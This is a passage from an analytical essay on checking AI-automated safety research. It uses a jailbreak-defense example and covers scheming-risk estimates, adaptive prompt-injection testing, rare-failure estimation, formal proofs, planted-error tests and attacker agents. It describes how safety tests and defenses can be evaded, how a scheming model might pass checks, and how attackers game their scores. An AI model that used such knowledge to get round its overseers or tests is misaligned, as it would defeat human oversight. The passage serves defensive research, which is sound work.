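Shared errors do the most damage when someone combines many studies. Bowkis and colleagues describe a program in which agents help produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming. The research agents are honest in this scenario, but the model they are assessing may not be. If the estimated risk is low enough, the developer deploys the new model, which then helps assess its successor.

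Such an assessment can be badly wrong even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do. Their example doesn't include numbers, but some are easy to add.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming before anyone studies it. The odds of scheming are then 20 to 80, or 1/4. Each study is twice as likely to give a favorable result if the model is safe. To keep things simple, say that a safe model always gets a favorable result and a scheming model gets one half the time. If the studies are independent, each favorable result halves the odds, so after ten of them:

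odds of scheming = 1/4 × (1/2)^10 = 1/4,096

That is a chance of about 0.02%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that if it is, every study will come out favorable whatever the model is like. A scheming model can now get ten favorable results in two ways. Either the theory is false, or the theory is true and the model passes ten times by luck:

chance of ten favorable results if scheming = 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)^10 ≈ 0.101

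A safe model gets ten favorable results in either case, so for a safe model the chance is 1. The new odds are:

odds of scheming = 1/4 × 0.101 ≈ 0.025

The chance is then about 2.5%, a hundred times higher than before. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the theory is false, which more studies of the same kind can't rule out. Ten more favorable studies would lower the chance only from 2.46% to 2.44%. Someone who assumed the studies were independent would put it at about 1 in 4 million. A single equally informative study that didn't rely on the theory would halve the chance.

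The result is worse if safe models sometimes get unfavorable results. If a safe model has a 90% chance of a favorable result and a scheming model has a 45% chance, ten favorable studies leave a 5.7% chance that the model is scheming. An unbroken run of favorable results then suggests that the studies may not distinguish safe models from scheming ones.

For the chat model, the shared assumption might be that attackers will write prompts like those in the benchmarks. Ten studies could all confirm that the model refuses such prompts, and none of them would have tested the assumption.

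Giving each AI-written paper less weight doesn't prevent false confidence once there are enough papers. People who know that such research can be unreliable will discount it, and while there are few papers, the main harm might be wasted effort. Suppose a cautious reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is unsafe. She treats each favorable study as only 1.2 times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it is unsafe, rather than twice as likely. Ten studies lower her estimate to 3.9%, which is reasonable. A hundred lower it to about 3 in a billion, although the theory they all rely on is as doubtful as before. She needs to limit how much all the studies together can change her mind, which requires knowing what assumptions they share. Some are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique, but others may be unknown to everyone involved.

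### Checking work that one could not do

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the problem begins with the people who commission the work. His essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't get her to understand that this is impossible. Wentworth expects that people who hand alignment research to AI, like the client, won't know what to ask for or recognize when they haven't received it. People usually improve things by noticing problems and fixing them, but this doesn't work if they can't see the problems.

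In one of his examples, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. A colleague examines the model's inner workings and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss decides to trust the answer. But the model was only predicting what text would normally follow such a question, so its answer has no bearing on whether the plan is good. They had ruled out deception but hadn't considered this possibility.

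A reviewer replied below Wentworth's essay that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it, so people can get some value from work they couldn't have done themselves. Otherwise, the reviewer argues, someone who really had solved alignment couldn't convince anybody. Everyday life has many examples of this, such as people who couldn't design a phone but can tell whether it makes calls.

The reply holds when a failure is easy to see. If an agent says it has found a prompt that breaks the chat model, the developer can try the prompt. Checking can still be slow, as it was for the attack on weakened AES, but she has a specific attack to examine. If an agent says that no such prompt exists, she has to search for one herself, which is the work the agent should have done. Wentworth's argument is stronger here. Her search can also fail, as it did for the experts who reviewed HAWK and missed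 its weakness.

Deployment can reveal a failure that reviewers missed. If a user shares a working jailbreak for a chat model, the developer can see the problem and fix it, though the model will have given some harmful answers by then. With a much more capable model that may be scheming, the first visible failure could be irreversible. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the AI Security Institute's alignment team, suggests that this could make alignment research harder to automate than work on making models more capable. Researchers may have few alignment tasks on which they can safely use trial and error.

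Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating empirical alignment research, because much of it looks like normal science and people have a good record of judging that. His optimism fits most of the jailbreak paper, since a competent reviewer can judge the data, the controls and the average refusal rate even if she could never have run the experiments. But the paper may also lead a developer to release the model to people who will search for a way past its training, and the reviewer can't tell from a careful reading whether they will find one.

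Wentworth advises people to learn more about alignment before they hand the work over, and he thinks even partial understanding helps. A reviewer who knows how earlier jailbreak training failed is more likely to ask whether the new method would fail the same way. She may still miss a kind of attack that nobody has seen before.

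## How automated safety work could be verified

A reviewer who can't judge the chat model's jailbreak training by reading the paper can still test the model. She could try new benchmarks, have someone attack the model, estimate how often rare failures happen, or ask for a mathematical proof. The later checks are stronger but harder to apply to a language model. A developer can also test the reviewers by planting errors in the research and counting how many they catch.

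### New tests on new data

The easiest check is to run the finished method on prompts and models that the agents didn't use to develop it. If the chat model still refuses, the method does more than fit their benchmarks.

A held-out test is more informative when its data differs more from the data the agents worked on. In Chen and colleagues' single-benchmark run, the held-out test was too similar to the benchmark the agents had used. A tester should therefore write her prompts after the agents finish and include disguises that none of the old benchmarks contained. She can use each new test only once, because the agents would start optimizing for it if the developer kept sending failed methods back to them and retesting.

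Many tests also ask each question only once, which hides failures that depend on chance. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five models. Phi-4, a larger relative of the chat model in the running example, gave a harmful answer to 1% of them on a single try with the randomness switched off. With the randomness on and 10,000 tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 27.1% of them. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied at 1.6% on a single try but reached 74.0% and 63.9% after 10,000 tries, a difference that a test with one try per question can miss.

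A new test of a jailbreak defense directly measures what matters, which is whether the model gives a harmful answer. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the alignment of a very capable model can't be measured directly. Developers can't safely put such a model where it could do serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to use indirect measures, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. New data makes an indirect measure more reliable, but doesn't make it a more direct measure of alignment.

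### Adaptive evaluation as a condition of acceptance

A developer could accept a safety measure only after someone who knows how it works has tried to break it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, June 2026) sets out a protocol for this. The researchers work at LaunchSafe, which builds security tools for AI agents.

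Their protocol covers defenses that put a set of rules between an AI agent and its tools, so that the agent can't send money or email unless the rules allow it. The attacker knows the rules, controls some of the text that the agent reads, and can revise an attack after seeing it fail. The attacker can't change the model or the program that enforces the rules. The tester then measures four things:

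- how often an attack leads to the harmful action
- how much of its normal work the agent still completes, compared with an undefended agent
- how often the agent asks the user to approve an action
- how much extra computing the defense needs

Approval requests matter because a defense can look secure by passing every hard decision to the user, who may get tired of the requests and start approving everything.

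The protocol doesn't fix a budget for the attacker, and a standard for acceptance would need one. Narisetty and colleagues quote results for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A company could truthfully publish any of these as the model's failure rate. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The actual figure of 63.0% suggests that some situations are much easier to attack than others, so a tester should report results for each kind of situation at several budgets.

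The attacker's skill matters as much as the budget, as a trial by Narisetty and colleagues shows. They tested Progent, a defense that limits which tools an agent can use and how, on an agent running a small Qwen model. A standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack they designed for Progent succeeded less often than the standard attack, at 2.6%.

The adaptive attack's 2.6% success rate against Progent mostly shows that the attack was weak. An attacker who knows the defense can still use the standard attack, which succeeded 4.2% of the time, so the best attack must do at least that well. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the changes meant to get the adaptive attack past Progent also made the agent less likely to obey it, and they say the low figure may owe as much to a weak attack as to a strong defense. When an adaptive attack does worse than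 a fixed one, it is a warning sign that the test may be too weak.

With Progent, the agent also completed fewer of its tasks under attack, about 26% compared with 45.2% without the defense, and needed roughly 15 times as many calls to a language model. A developer who saw only how often attacks succeeded might adopt the defense without knowing that the agent would complete about two fifths fewer tasks.

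For the chat model, a developer would set the terms of the test before the agents start. The attackers might get the model's weights, a full description of its training and two weeks to work. The developer would accept the method only if few attacks succeeded at each of several budgets and the model still answered harmless requests. A pass would show that those attackers rarely succeeded within those budgets, but a better attacker might still succeed. Each pass should be dated, because it becomes less informative as AI agents reduce the resources an attack requires.

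### Estimating failures too rare to see

Adaptive evaluation is a search for prompts that elicit harmful answers. A developer may also want to know how often a given prompt produces a harmful answer when nobody is attacking, even if this happens too rarely to show up in an ordinary test.

Angell and colleagues estimate this with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They make an unsafe copy of the model by shifting its internal activity toward that of a model giving harmful answers. They collect answers from the copy, where harmful ones are common, and then correct for the fact that the original would rarely have written them:

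estimated failure rate = average over the copy's answers of [harmful × (original's probability of writing the answer / copy's probability of writing it)]

Here "harmful" is 1 if a judge rates the answer harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy gives one half the time. Each harmful answer is then 5,000 times as likely to come from the copy (assuming, for simplicity, that the ratio is always the same), so it counts as 1/5,000. Of 500 answers from the copy, about 250 are harmful, and together they count as 250/5,000, or 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives an average of 1 in 10,000, which matches the original's rate. A tester who took 500 answers from the original instead would see no harmful ones 95% of the time.

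In practice the ratios vary, and a few very large ones can ruin the estimate, so the copy has to stay close to the original. The researchers blend the two models, or let the copy write only the beginning of an answer before the original takes over, and they search for the settings that give the most stable estimates. The method matched direct counts from 10,000 answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

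A low estimate does not provide a worst-case guarantee, because it applies to only one prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without designing the rewordings as attacks. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion. For the worst rewording, it was 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher. Someone who sent that rewording 1,000 times would have a 78% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

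The researchers also estimated the risk for 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and used the results to forecast how bad the worst of the others would be. The forecasts were accurate, but both groups came from the same source, whereas an attacker chooses prompts because they are unlike the ones the developer measured.

The method also needs access to the model's weights, and so far it has covered only single answers from models that don't reason before they reply. It relies on an AI judge, so it can't count kinds of harm that the judge doesn't recognize. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem for models whose inner workings the tester can't see. Researchers are already using AI to build such tools, so the tools may need checking too. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) discloses AI help with its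 proofs, experiments and interpretation.

### Machine-checked proof

A proof can cover every possible input to a program, which no amount of sampling can do. In formal verification, someone writes a precise mathematical statement about a program, called a specification, and then proves that the program satisfies it. A small program called a proof checker checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits AI very well because the checker rejects any invalid proof, however convincing it looks, so nobody has to trust the agent that wrote it.

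The labor required used to be the main obstacle to formal verification. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the startup Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). This comparison somewhat overstates Claude's advantage, because the seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification says, which is much harder than proving that a program doesn't crash.

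The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs. Each proof shows that the compiled test program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 megabytes. This replaces an average-case test with a worst-case requirement, which is the change the chat model needs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, and the work also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

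The guarantee holds within a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with one thread and a fixed amount of memory. It doesn't cover other ways of calling the libraries or hardware faults. The security firm Zellic has done similar work for the more common x86 processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, says that proofs about compiled code require less trust because a compiler bug can't undermine them.

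The proofs also don't rule out bugs that make a program do the wrong thing without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs break implicit rules about how software should behave and rarely cause a failure that automated tools detect. Home Assistant's exposed error log was a vulnerability of this kind, and a proof that the software never crashes could have succeeded while the log was still exposed.

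### Proving the wrong thing

A proof checker can confirm that a proof meets its specification, but not that the specification matches what its author meant. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI, or 13%, did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. Asking an AI to translate a plain description into a specification doesn't solve this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that such translations usually follow the rules of the formal language but often get the meaning wrong, which can give false assurance.

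Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, see specification and modeling as the new bottleneck. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". He notes that even seL4, which experts reviewed closely, had bugs.

In another part of the Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python. The proof didn't establish that the interpreter behaved like real Python, so the project ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both. The results matched 99.95% of the time, which leaves roughly 850 programs that behaved differently. OpenNET says these were known edge cases. Even so, confidence that the proof matched the real system came from an average-case test. *A Structured Approach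 to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists that match among the things a safety argument has to establish before it can rely on a proof.

Nobody can yet specify precisely what it means for a model to be safe. People can accept Claude's 17.4-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis without reading it because the statement it proves is short and mathematicians agree on what it means. "Harmful answer" has no short, agreed definition. The same chemistry explanation may be fine for a student but dangerous for someone who is missing only that step.

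A developer could define harmful text as anything a classifier scores as harmful, then try to prove that the chat model never writes it. The proof would not rule out harmful text that the classifier misses. The claim would also be false for any language model that uses ordinary random sampling, because such a model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability. The specification would have to set an acceptable probability instead, and the developer would have to prove that the model meets it, even though the model has billions of parameters and no one understands it in detail.

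Proof is more useful for the ordinary software around the model. A developer could prove that every reply passes through a filter before it reaches the user, or that an agent can't send an email unless a rule permits it. Rules about actions suit this approach because a program can check whether an agent sent an email without understanding the email. However, such rules don't help when the text itself is harmful, and nearly all the harm a chat model can do comes from its text.

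### Testing the reviewers

Reviewers have to judge whatever proof and testing leave open, so a developer needs to know how well those reviewers catch errors. The developer can measure this by planting errors in a body of research and counting how many the reviewers catch. The fraction caught also helps give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain.

Suppose a developer plants 40 errors in a stack of papers by automated researchers. Reviewers who don't know which errors are planted catch 30 of the planted errors and 12 real ones. If real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, the reviewers caught about three quarters of the real ones too. The stack would then have started with about 16 real errors, and about four would be left.

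The overall rate can hide the fact that reviewers miss most of the serious errors. Suppose 30 of the planted errors were wrong figures and 10 were missing attacks, and the reviewers caught 28 of the wrong figures but only two of the missing attacks. Suppose also that the 12 real errors they found were 11 wrong figures and one missing attack. Then about one wrong figure and four missing attacks remain. The total is much the same as before, but most of the remaining errors could make a safety measure fail. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, every error that all the AI reviewers missed was an omission, which suggests that developers should expect a similar pattern.

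Planting a missing attack takes more work than changing a number, because the developer has to train a chat model that resists the attacks in every benchmark but has one weak spot she knows about. She then submits a paper about the model in which every sentence is true. The reviewers succeed only if they find the weak spot or decline to approve the model without a proper attack.

The same idea works for an overall safety assessment. A developer could give the reviewers ten otherwise sound studies that all rest on an assumption she knows is false, and see how confident they become. She could also reuse mistakes that agents have made, such as the file name that reveals a test for scheming, because reviewers may find errors invented by people easiest to spot.

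A tester can plant only the kinds of weakness they have already thought of. A high catch rate shows that the reviewers can find known kinds of weakness, but it gives much less reason to expect them to find new kinds. Reviewers may also work harder than usual if they suspect a test.

### Whether a justified scheme still needs the agents

Each of these checks needs an argument that passing it means the chat model is safe enough. If people design the tests and accept whatever method passes, people have to supply that argument, because the agents' work doesn't. The agents and the tests are then, in effect, a single human-written safety method that searches until something passes. It deserves as much scrutiny as any other human-written method, including whether the agents' search is strong enough to make the tests misleading.

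A good argument for one scheme may also support a simpler one. If a developer could show that her attackers find every weakness that matters, she might train the chat model directly against them, as adversarial training does for image classifiers, and skip the agents' search through 150 methods. That scheme would have fewer parts and be easier to analyze.

People who make this argument think it is worth looking for a simpler scheme, but they don't claim that one always exists. They also accept that automation could still make the work much faster. They think people could get around the argument by checking the agents' own reasoning and any new kinds of experiment the agents invent, but that brings back all the difficulties of review. Nobody yet has a well-developed argument for trusting automated safety work, so the idea is hard to test on a real case.

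Formal verification is the closest thing to a test of the argument, and it supports only half of it. People designed the proof checker and understand very well why a proof that passes it is valid, but that didn't give them an easier way to write 180 million lines of proof. Knowing how to recognize a solution may not help people find one, so agents remain useful when finding one takes a lot of work.

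The argument is stronger for the kind of work that Chen and colleagues' agents did, because the agents often converged on familiar recipes. A developer with tests she trusted could probably get much of the benefit by running the common recipe herself, so the hard part of such problems is having trustworthy tests.

### The five checks on the chat model

A developer who wanted to release the chat model publicly could use all five checks, since each covers something the others leave out.

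| Check | What she would do | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tests | Send fresh prompts in unfamiliar disguises, many times each, and repeat the training on another model | The refusals don't depend on the agents' benchmarks | Phrasings that nobody sampled |
| Adaptive evaluation | Give attackers the weights, the training details and a fixed budget, and measure how many harmless requests the model still answers | These attackers failed at this price, and the model is still useful | More skilled, better funded or later attackers |
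| Rare-failure estimation | Sample answers from an unsafe copy and correct for how unlikely they are | Harmful answers to the measured prompts are rare | Other wordings, and harm that the judge doesn't recognize |
| Machine-checked proof | Prove that every reply goes through the filter | No prompt can make a reply skip the filter | Harmful replies that the filter lets through |
| Planted errors | Slip in papers about chat models with known weak spots | Reviewers can catch that kind of weakness | Kinds of weakness that nobody has thought to plant |

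## Who should look for worst-case failures

Most of these checks depend on somebody thinking of ways the chat model could fail. The developer could ask people to do this, give the job to a separate team of agents, or train the agents that build the safety measures to do it themselves.

### People choose the threats

Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods that score well, and people refine the best ones. This is appealing partly because an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour.

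In the study, runs that started from a researcher's idea scored no higher than runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This is weak evidence against human involvement, because people had chosen the benchmarks for both sets of runs. The experiment varied only who picked the first training method, which the proposal leaves to agents anyway. Chen and colleagues also say the comparison doesn't test whether human ideas help, because all the agents had read the same survey of earlier research.

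The scores couldn't have shown whether human direction makes models harder to break, which is the benefit that matters most here. Suppose a researcher suggests a training method that stops a family of jailbreaks, none of which appear in the benchmarks. The model becomes safer against attackers, but its score doesn't change, so an agent trying to raise the score has good reason to drop the idea. To measure this benefit, somebody would have to attack the finished models from both sets of runs with the same budget.

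People are most needed to look for failures when no benchmark exists. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no score to improve if a failure is new, or was too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. They suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a full test, but someone still has to notice those examples.

A team may need only one or two people who are skilled at looking for worst-case failures. In *Security Mindset*, an essay on lessons from more than 20 years of software security failures, a practitioner recalls that most engineers were hard to teach this habit, but that developing one or two security "champions" in a team greatly improved its chances. The practitioner also asked for three "abuser stories" with every new feature, such as what happens if a customer tries to pay a negative amount.

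This is one person's recollection, with no figures, but it suggests that a developer doesn't need every researcher, human or AI, to have a security mindset if someone who has one decides what the team must test. That person also needs the authority to delay a release or change the agents' score, and would probably achieve little without it. According to the same essay, leadership support, and especially incentives, most reliably predict an organization's rate of security defects.

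But people can't attack everything the agents produce. Spending one hour on each of the 1,601 methods in Chen and colleagues' study would take one person 40 working weeks and cost about $240,000, and an hour is far too short for a serious attack.

### A separate team attacks

Agents can attack at that volume, and they do it well when they have a clear goal and can see whether an attack worked. If one team builds the jailbreak defense and another is rewarded only for breaking it, the search for worst-case failures can be graded by its outcome. The attackers can then iteratively optimize for harmful answers, as the builders do for refusals.

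Separation also helps because models judge their own work leniently. Khullar and colleagues found that this bias is strongest when a model rates something it has just produced, and much weaker or absent when it rates work by people or other models. So a developer who tests an agent's self-criticism on other people's code will probably overestimate how well the agent criticizes its own.

OpenAI has used separate attackers on a very large scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026, *GPT-Red*) trained an attacking model alongside a varied group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward for causing a real failure, such as getting a defender to obey instructions hidden in a web page. Automatic checks gave it no reward for attacks that broke the rules. The defenders earned a reward for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so they couldn't win by refusing to do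 anything.

GPT-Red found more working attacks than human specialists had in the same kind of scenario, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-5.6 the company's most robust model so far against prompt injection, but say that robustness "remains far from solved." They also use GPT-Red to evaluate models. A model trained against one attacker may have learned to resist that attacker in particular, so its final test should include a different attacker.

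An earlier version of this approach protected a product already in use. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that targeted the company's web-browsing agent and found kinds of attack that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist them and released it to all users. The company doesn't expect prompt injection ever to be fully solved, so it treats finding and fixing attacks as a permanent cycle.

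Smaller experiments suggest that it is worth training against an attacker that keeps adapting. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), training against an evolving attacker improved safety by 17.33% compared with training against a fixed one. The attacks also stayed varied, whereas the training algorithm in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) tended to make them more alike. A defender trained on similar attacks may do poorly against unfamiliar ones, so a developer should check how varied the attacks are as well as how often they succeed.

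### What a contest between people showed

Parker, Hicks and colleagues (2019), in *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, tried a similar arrangement with people, running three contests in which teams wrote software to a specification and then attacked each other's programs. Attackers had to submit a test case demonstrating each flaw, and for most flaws a program checked automatically whether the test case worked. In the first contest, the program accepted 9,482 of 24,796 reports. Without it, the organizers would have had to check more than 15,000 invalid reports by hand.

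A security flaw earned four times as many points as an ordinary bug, and teams that found the same flaw split the points. A flaw that four teams found earned each of them the same as an ordinary bug that only one team found. This rule would suit AI agents well because they often converge on the same methods.

Attacking teams that had also built a working program found significantly more security flaws than those that hadn't, which complicates the case for separate teams. They may simply have been better teams, since nobody assigned the roles at random, but building a program probably also teaches people where programs break. A developer could have her attackers build defenses too, as long as they don't attack their own.

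The other result is that builders often didn't fix the flaws reported to them. In the first contest, the builders' fixes dealt with fewer than a quarter of the accepted reports, even though fixing a flaw could win back points. Most of the low-scoring teams fixed nothing.

### Where separate attackers fall short

An attacking agent may have the same blind spots as the builder, particularly if both run on the same model. The developer can plant a weak spot in a model and check whether the attackers find it, to judge how much evidence of safety a failed attack provides.

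Attackers also optimize for whatever their score measures. In Parker and colleagues' third contest, a quirk in the rules let teams pass off ordinary bugs as security flaws, which were worth more, and the organizers noticed only afterwards. For the chat model, the score depends on a judge that flags harmful answers. Attackers might collect harmless answers that it wrongly flags, and they get no credit for harmful answers it misses.

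Some attacks are hard to score. To prove that a test for scheming can be fooled, an attacker would need a scheming model that passes it. Researchers can train a stand-in to hide a goal they chose, but a model that developed its own goal might hide it differently.

The attackers are also only as capable as current models. This may be enough for testing a public chat model, since its users have similar tools. But a monitor meant to restrain a more capable successor has to withstand that successor, which may be better at finding failures than any attacker the developer has. OpenAI gives its Atlas attacker an advantage by letting it read the defender's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. Extra access can make up for some lack of skill, but nobody has measured how much.

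### Training the builders to do it

The agents that build safety measures might also learn to find weaknesses in them. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents learn from their security mistakes. It used tasks on which three agents, all running on the same Qwen model, had written working but insecure code. Each agent saw the security tests it had failed and tried to fix its code, and these fixes succeeded 85.7% of the time. Each agent then started a new session with another task that invited the same type of flaw. The agents repeated the mistake in 26.7% of runs, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure.

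So the agents could usually repair the flaw, but they carried almost nothing over to later work. Written advice helped only when it was specific:

| Advice given before the task | How often the flaw appeared |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| All 218 principles from a standard security guide | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant principles from the guide | 23.3% |
| The relevant principle, rewritten for that class of code | 16.7% |
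| Instructions written for that exact task | 6.9% |

This may explain why naming the category of weakness helped the agents in SusVibes so little. A category name is closer to a general principle than to an instruction about the code the agent is working on.

Guo and colleagues then built a system that writes the specific advice itself. When an agent's code fails a security test, the system determines whether a principle was missing, ignored or misapplied, and rewrites it for that class of code. It keeps the change only if new runs produce more secure code and about as much working code as before. On types of task not used in this process, the share of working code that was secure rose from about 80% to between 97.1% and 98.5%.

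The starting figure of 80% is far higher than in SusVibes, so these tasks were easier. The benchmark counts code as secure if it passes the tests, and the system can learn only from failures that those tests detect. A developer could keep a similar library for jailbreak defenses, adding a lesson whenever attackers broke one, so that builders would repeat fewer old mistakes. But a library of past failures is closer to what Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia than to security mindset, and it may not help against new kinds of attack.

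In February 2025, AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer made a more general proposal to train agents for truth-seeking. If the training worked, an agent would look for evidence against its own safety measure because it would want to know whether the measure was safe.

The objection is that such training needs judges who can recognize good reasoning. If judges overlook a missing attack and reward a paper because it seems careful, the agents will learn to make their papers seem careful, not to look for the attack.

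A developer can avoid part of this problem by using questions that later events will answer. She could ask each builder how likely the attackers are to break its method within two weeks, and then penalize it by the square of its error:

penalty = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the attackers succeed and 0 if they don't. If they succeed, a builder that predicted a 5% chance of this gets a penalty of 0.90, while one that predicted 60% gets 0.16. Under this rule, an agent does best on average by stating its real estimate. It could also do well by building a terrible defense and predicting that it will fail, so the developer would still have to reward strong defenses. The forecasts would also cover only the developer's current attackers, who may miss what later attackers find.

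### Starting with the research that people can check

In his April 2025 essay, Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. In number-go-up work, they check whether a score improved. In what he calls normal science, they use experiments or formal methods such as mathematics. Conceptual research allows neither kind of check, so people can only think and argue about it. His examples of conceptual research include identifying threats and making an overall case for safety. He thinks people have a much weaker record of judging such work, since disagreements in fields like philosophy can last indefinitely.

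Under this division, looking for worst-case failures is partly empirical, because anyone can see whether an attack broke the chat model. Deciding which attackers to worry about, and whether the attacks were thorough enough, is largely conceptual.

Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first and using it to improve how people evaluate other research. For example, agents could run many experiments on debate, in which one AI argues for the right answer, another argues for a wrong one, and a judge who doesn't know the answer has to choose. Researchers could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help those people catch them. Methods that work could then help people judge conceptual alignment research. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an AI capable of top-level alignment research won't require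 major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

In a comment on the essay, Wentworth objects that empirical science already depends heavily on conceptual judgment. He had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals, and found figures of about 1 millisecond in some sources and about 10 in others. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers. He believes the shorter figure measures how long the chemicals take to drift out of the gap between cells, and that researchers wrongly assumed reabsorption removed them. To resolve the conflict, somebody has to suspect that an experiment isn't measuring what the researchers think it is.

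The same kind of mistake can happen with a safety benchmark. People may take a perfectly repeatable refusal rate as a measure of resistance to attackers when it measures how well the model recognizes a familiar style of prompt.

Carlsmith replies that his categories depend on how people can check a piece of work, however much conceptual thinking it takes to produce. Once an AI suggests that the shorter figure measures something else, scientists can probably test the suggestion. Wentworth answers that this works only when the AI points out a problem, because he can't check its claim that a paper is missing nothing. Carlsmith responds that if the AI isn't scheming, getting good suggestions from it is a similar problem in every science, and that companies will have strong commercial reasons to solve it. Wentworth roughly agrees about the commercial pressure but doubts that current training methods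 will be enough.

For safety measures, Wentworth's point about silence seems stronger, because the dangerous error is usually an attack that nobody mentioned. Carlsmith's plan can still reduce the problem. People can check every break that an attacking agent demonstrates, and a record of these breaks shows which assumptions have failed before. But the record doesn't show whether the list of threats is complete, so people should stay responsible for that list for now, while agents suggest additions.

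### Dividing the work on the chat model

Suppose the developer wants to release the chat model to the public. She could divide the work as follows. The hours are illustrative. The costs are based on the hourly rates in Chen and colleagues' study and exclude the computing needed to train and run the chat model.

| Work | Who does it | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the threats, write new tests and set the standard for release | One security specialist | 40 hours | $6,000 |
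| Build defenses, using lessons from earlier breaks | Five agents | 48 hours each | $960 |
| Attack the best few defenses | Five other agents, on different models | Two weeks each, day and night | $6,720 |
| Attack the one that holds up best | Two people new to the project | 80 hours each | $24,000 |
| Check the results and decide on release | The specialist | 20 hours | $3,000 |

The total is $40,680. Building the defenses accounts for about 2% of it and human labor for about 81%.

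Dropping the human attackers is the obvious way to save money, but the developer would then rely on agents to think of everything a determined user might try. GPT-Red's results suggest that the best attacking agents may already find more failures than people do, but people may still find different ones. The developer could list the failures that only the human attackers find, and use fewer people if the list stays empty over several projects.

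Leaving out the attacking agents would save only $6,720, and the human attackers would then spend expensive hours on weaknesses that an agent could have found. Leaving out the specialist's first week would be a worse way to save money, because both teams of agents might then work on the wrong threat.

The whole process also takes about six weeks if the steps run one after another, although the builders finish in two days. If the human attackers break the chosen defense, another round of building and attacking costs $31,680 and takes more than four weeks. The second round should use new human attackers where possible, since the builders will have fitted the repair to what the first pair found.

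She wouldn't need all this for every failure. Users seldom try to cause hallucination, so to reduce it she could have a person write good tests and leave most of the rest to agents. A monitor for a much more capable model would need more of the specialist's time, and no amount of spending on today's attackers would show that the monitor could withstand that model.

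## How fast to hand over safety research

In the plan for the chat model, the builders finish in two days, but the whole process takes about six weeks. A developer in a hurry could give the agents their next problem while people are still testing the last result. If she keeps doing this, she builds up a stock of safety measures that nobody has tried to break.

An AI developer could slow delegation by waiting until people have checked the earlier work before giving agents more safety research. It could also slow capability development, which is how quickly it and its rivals build more powerful models. If it slows only delegation, new models arrive as fast as before but the measures meant to control them arrive later, so safety work falls further behind.

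### The backlog from one run

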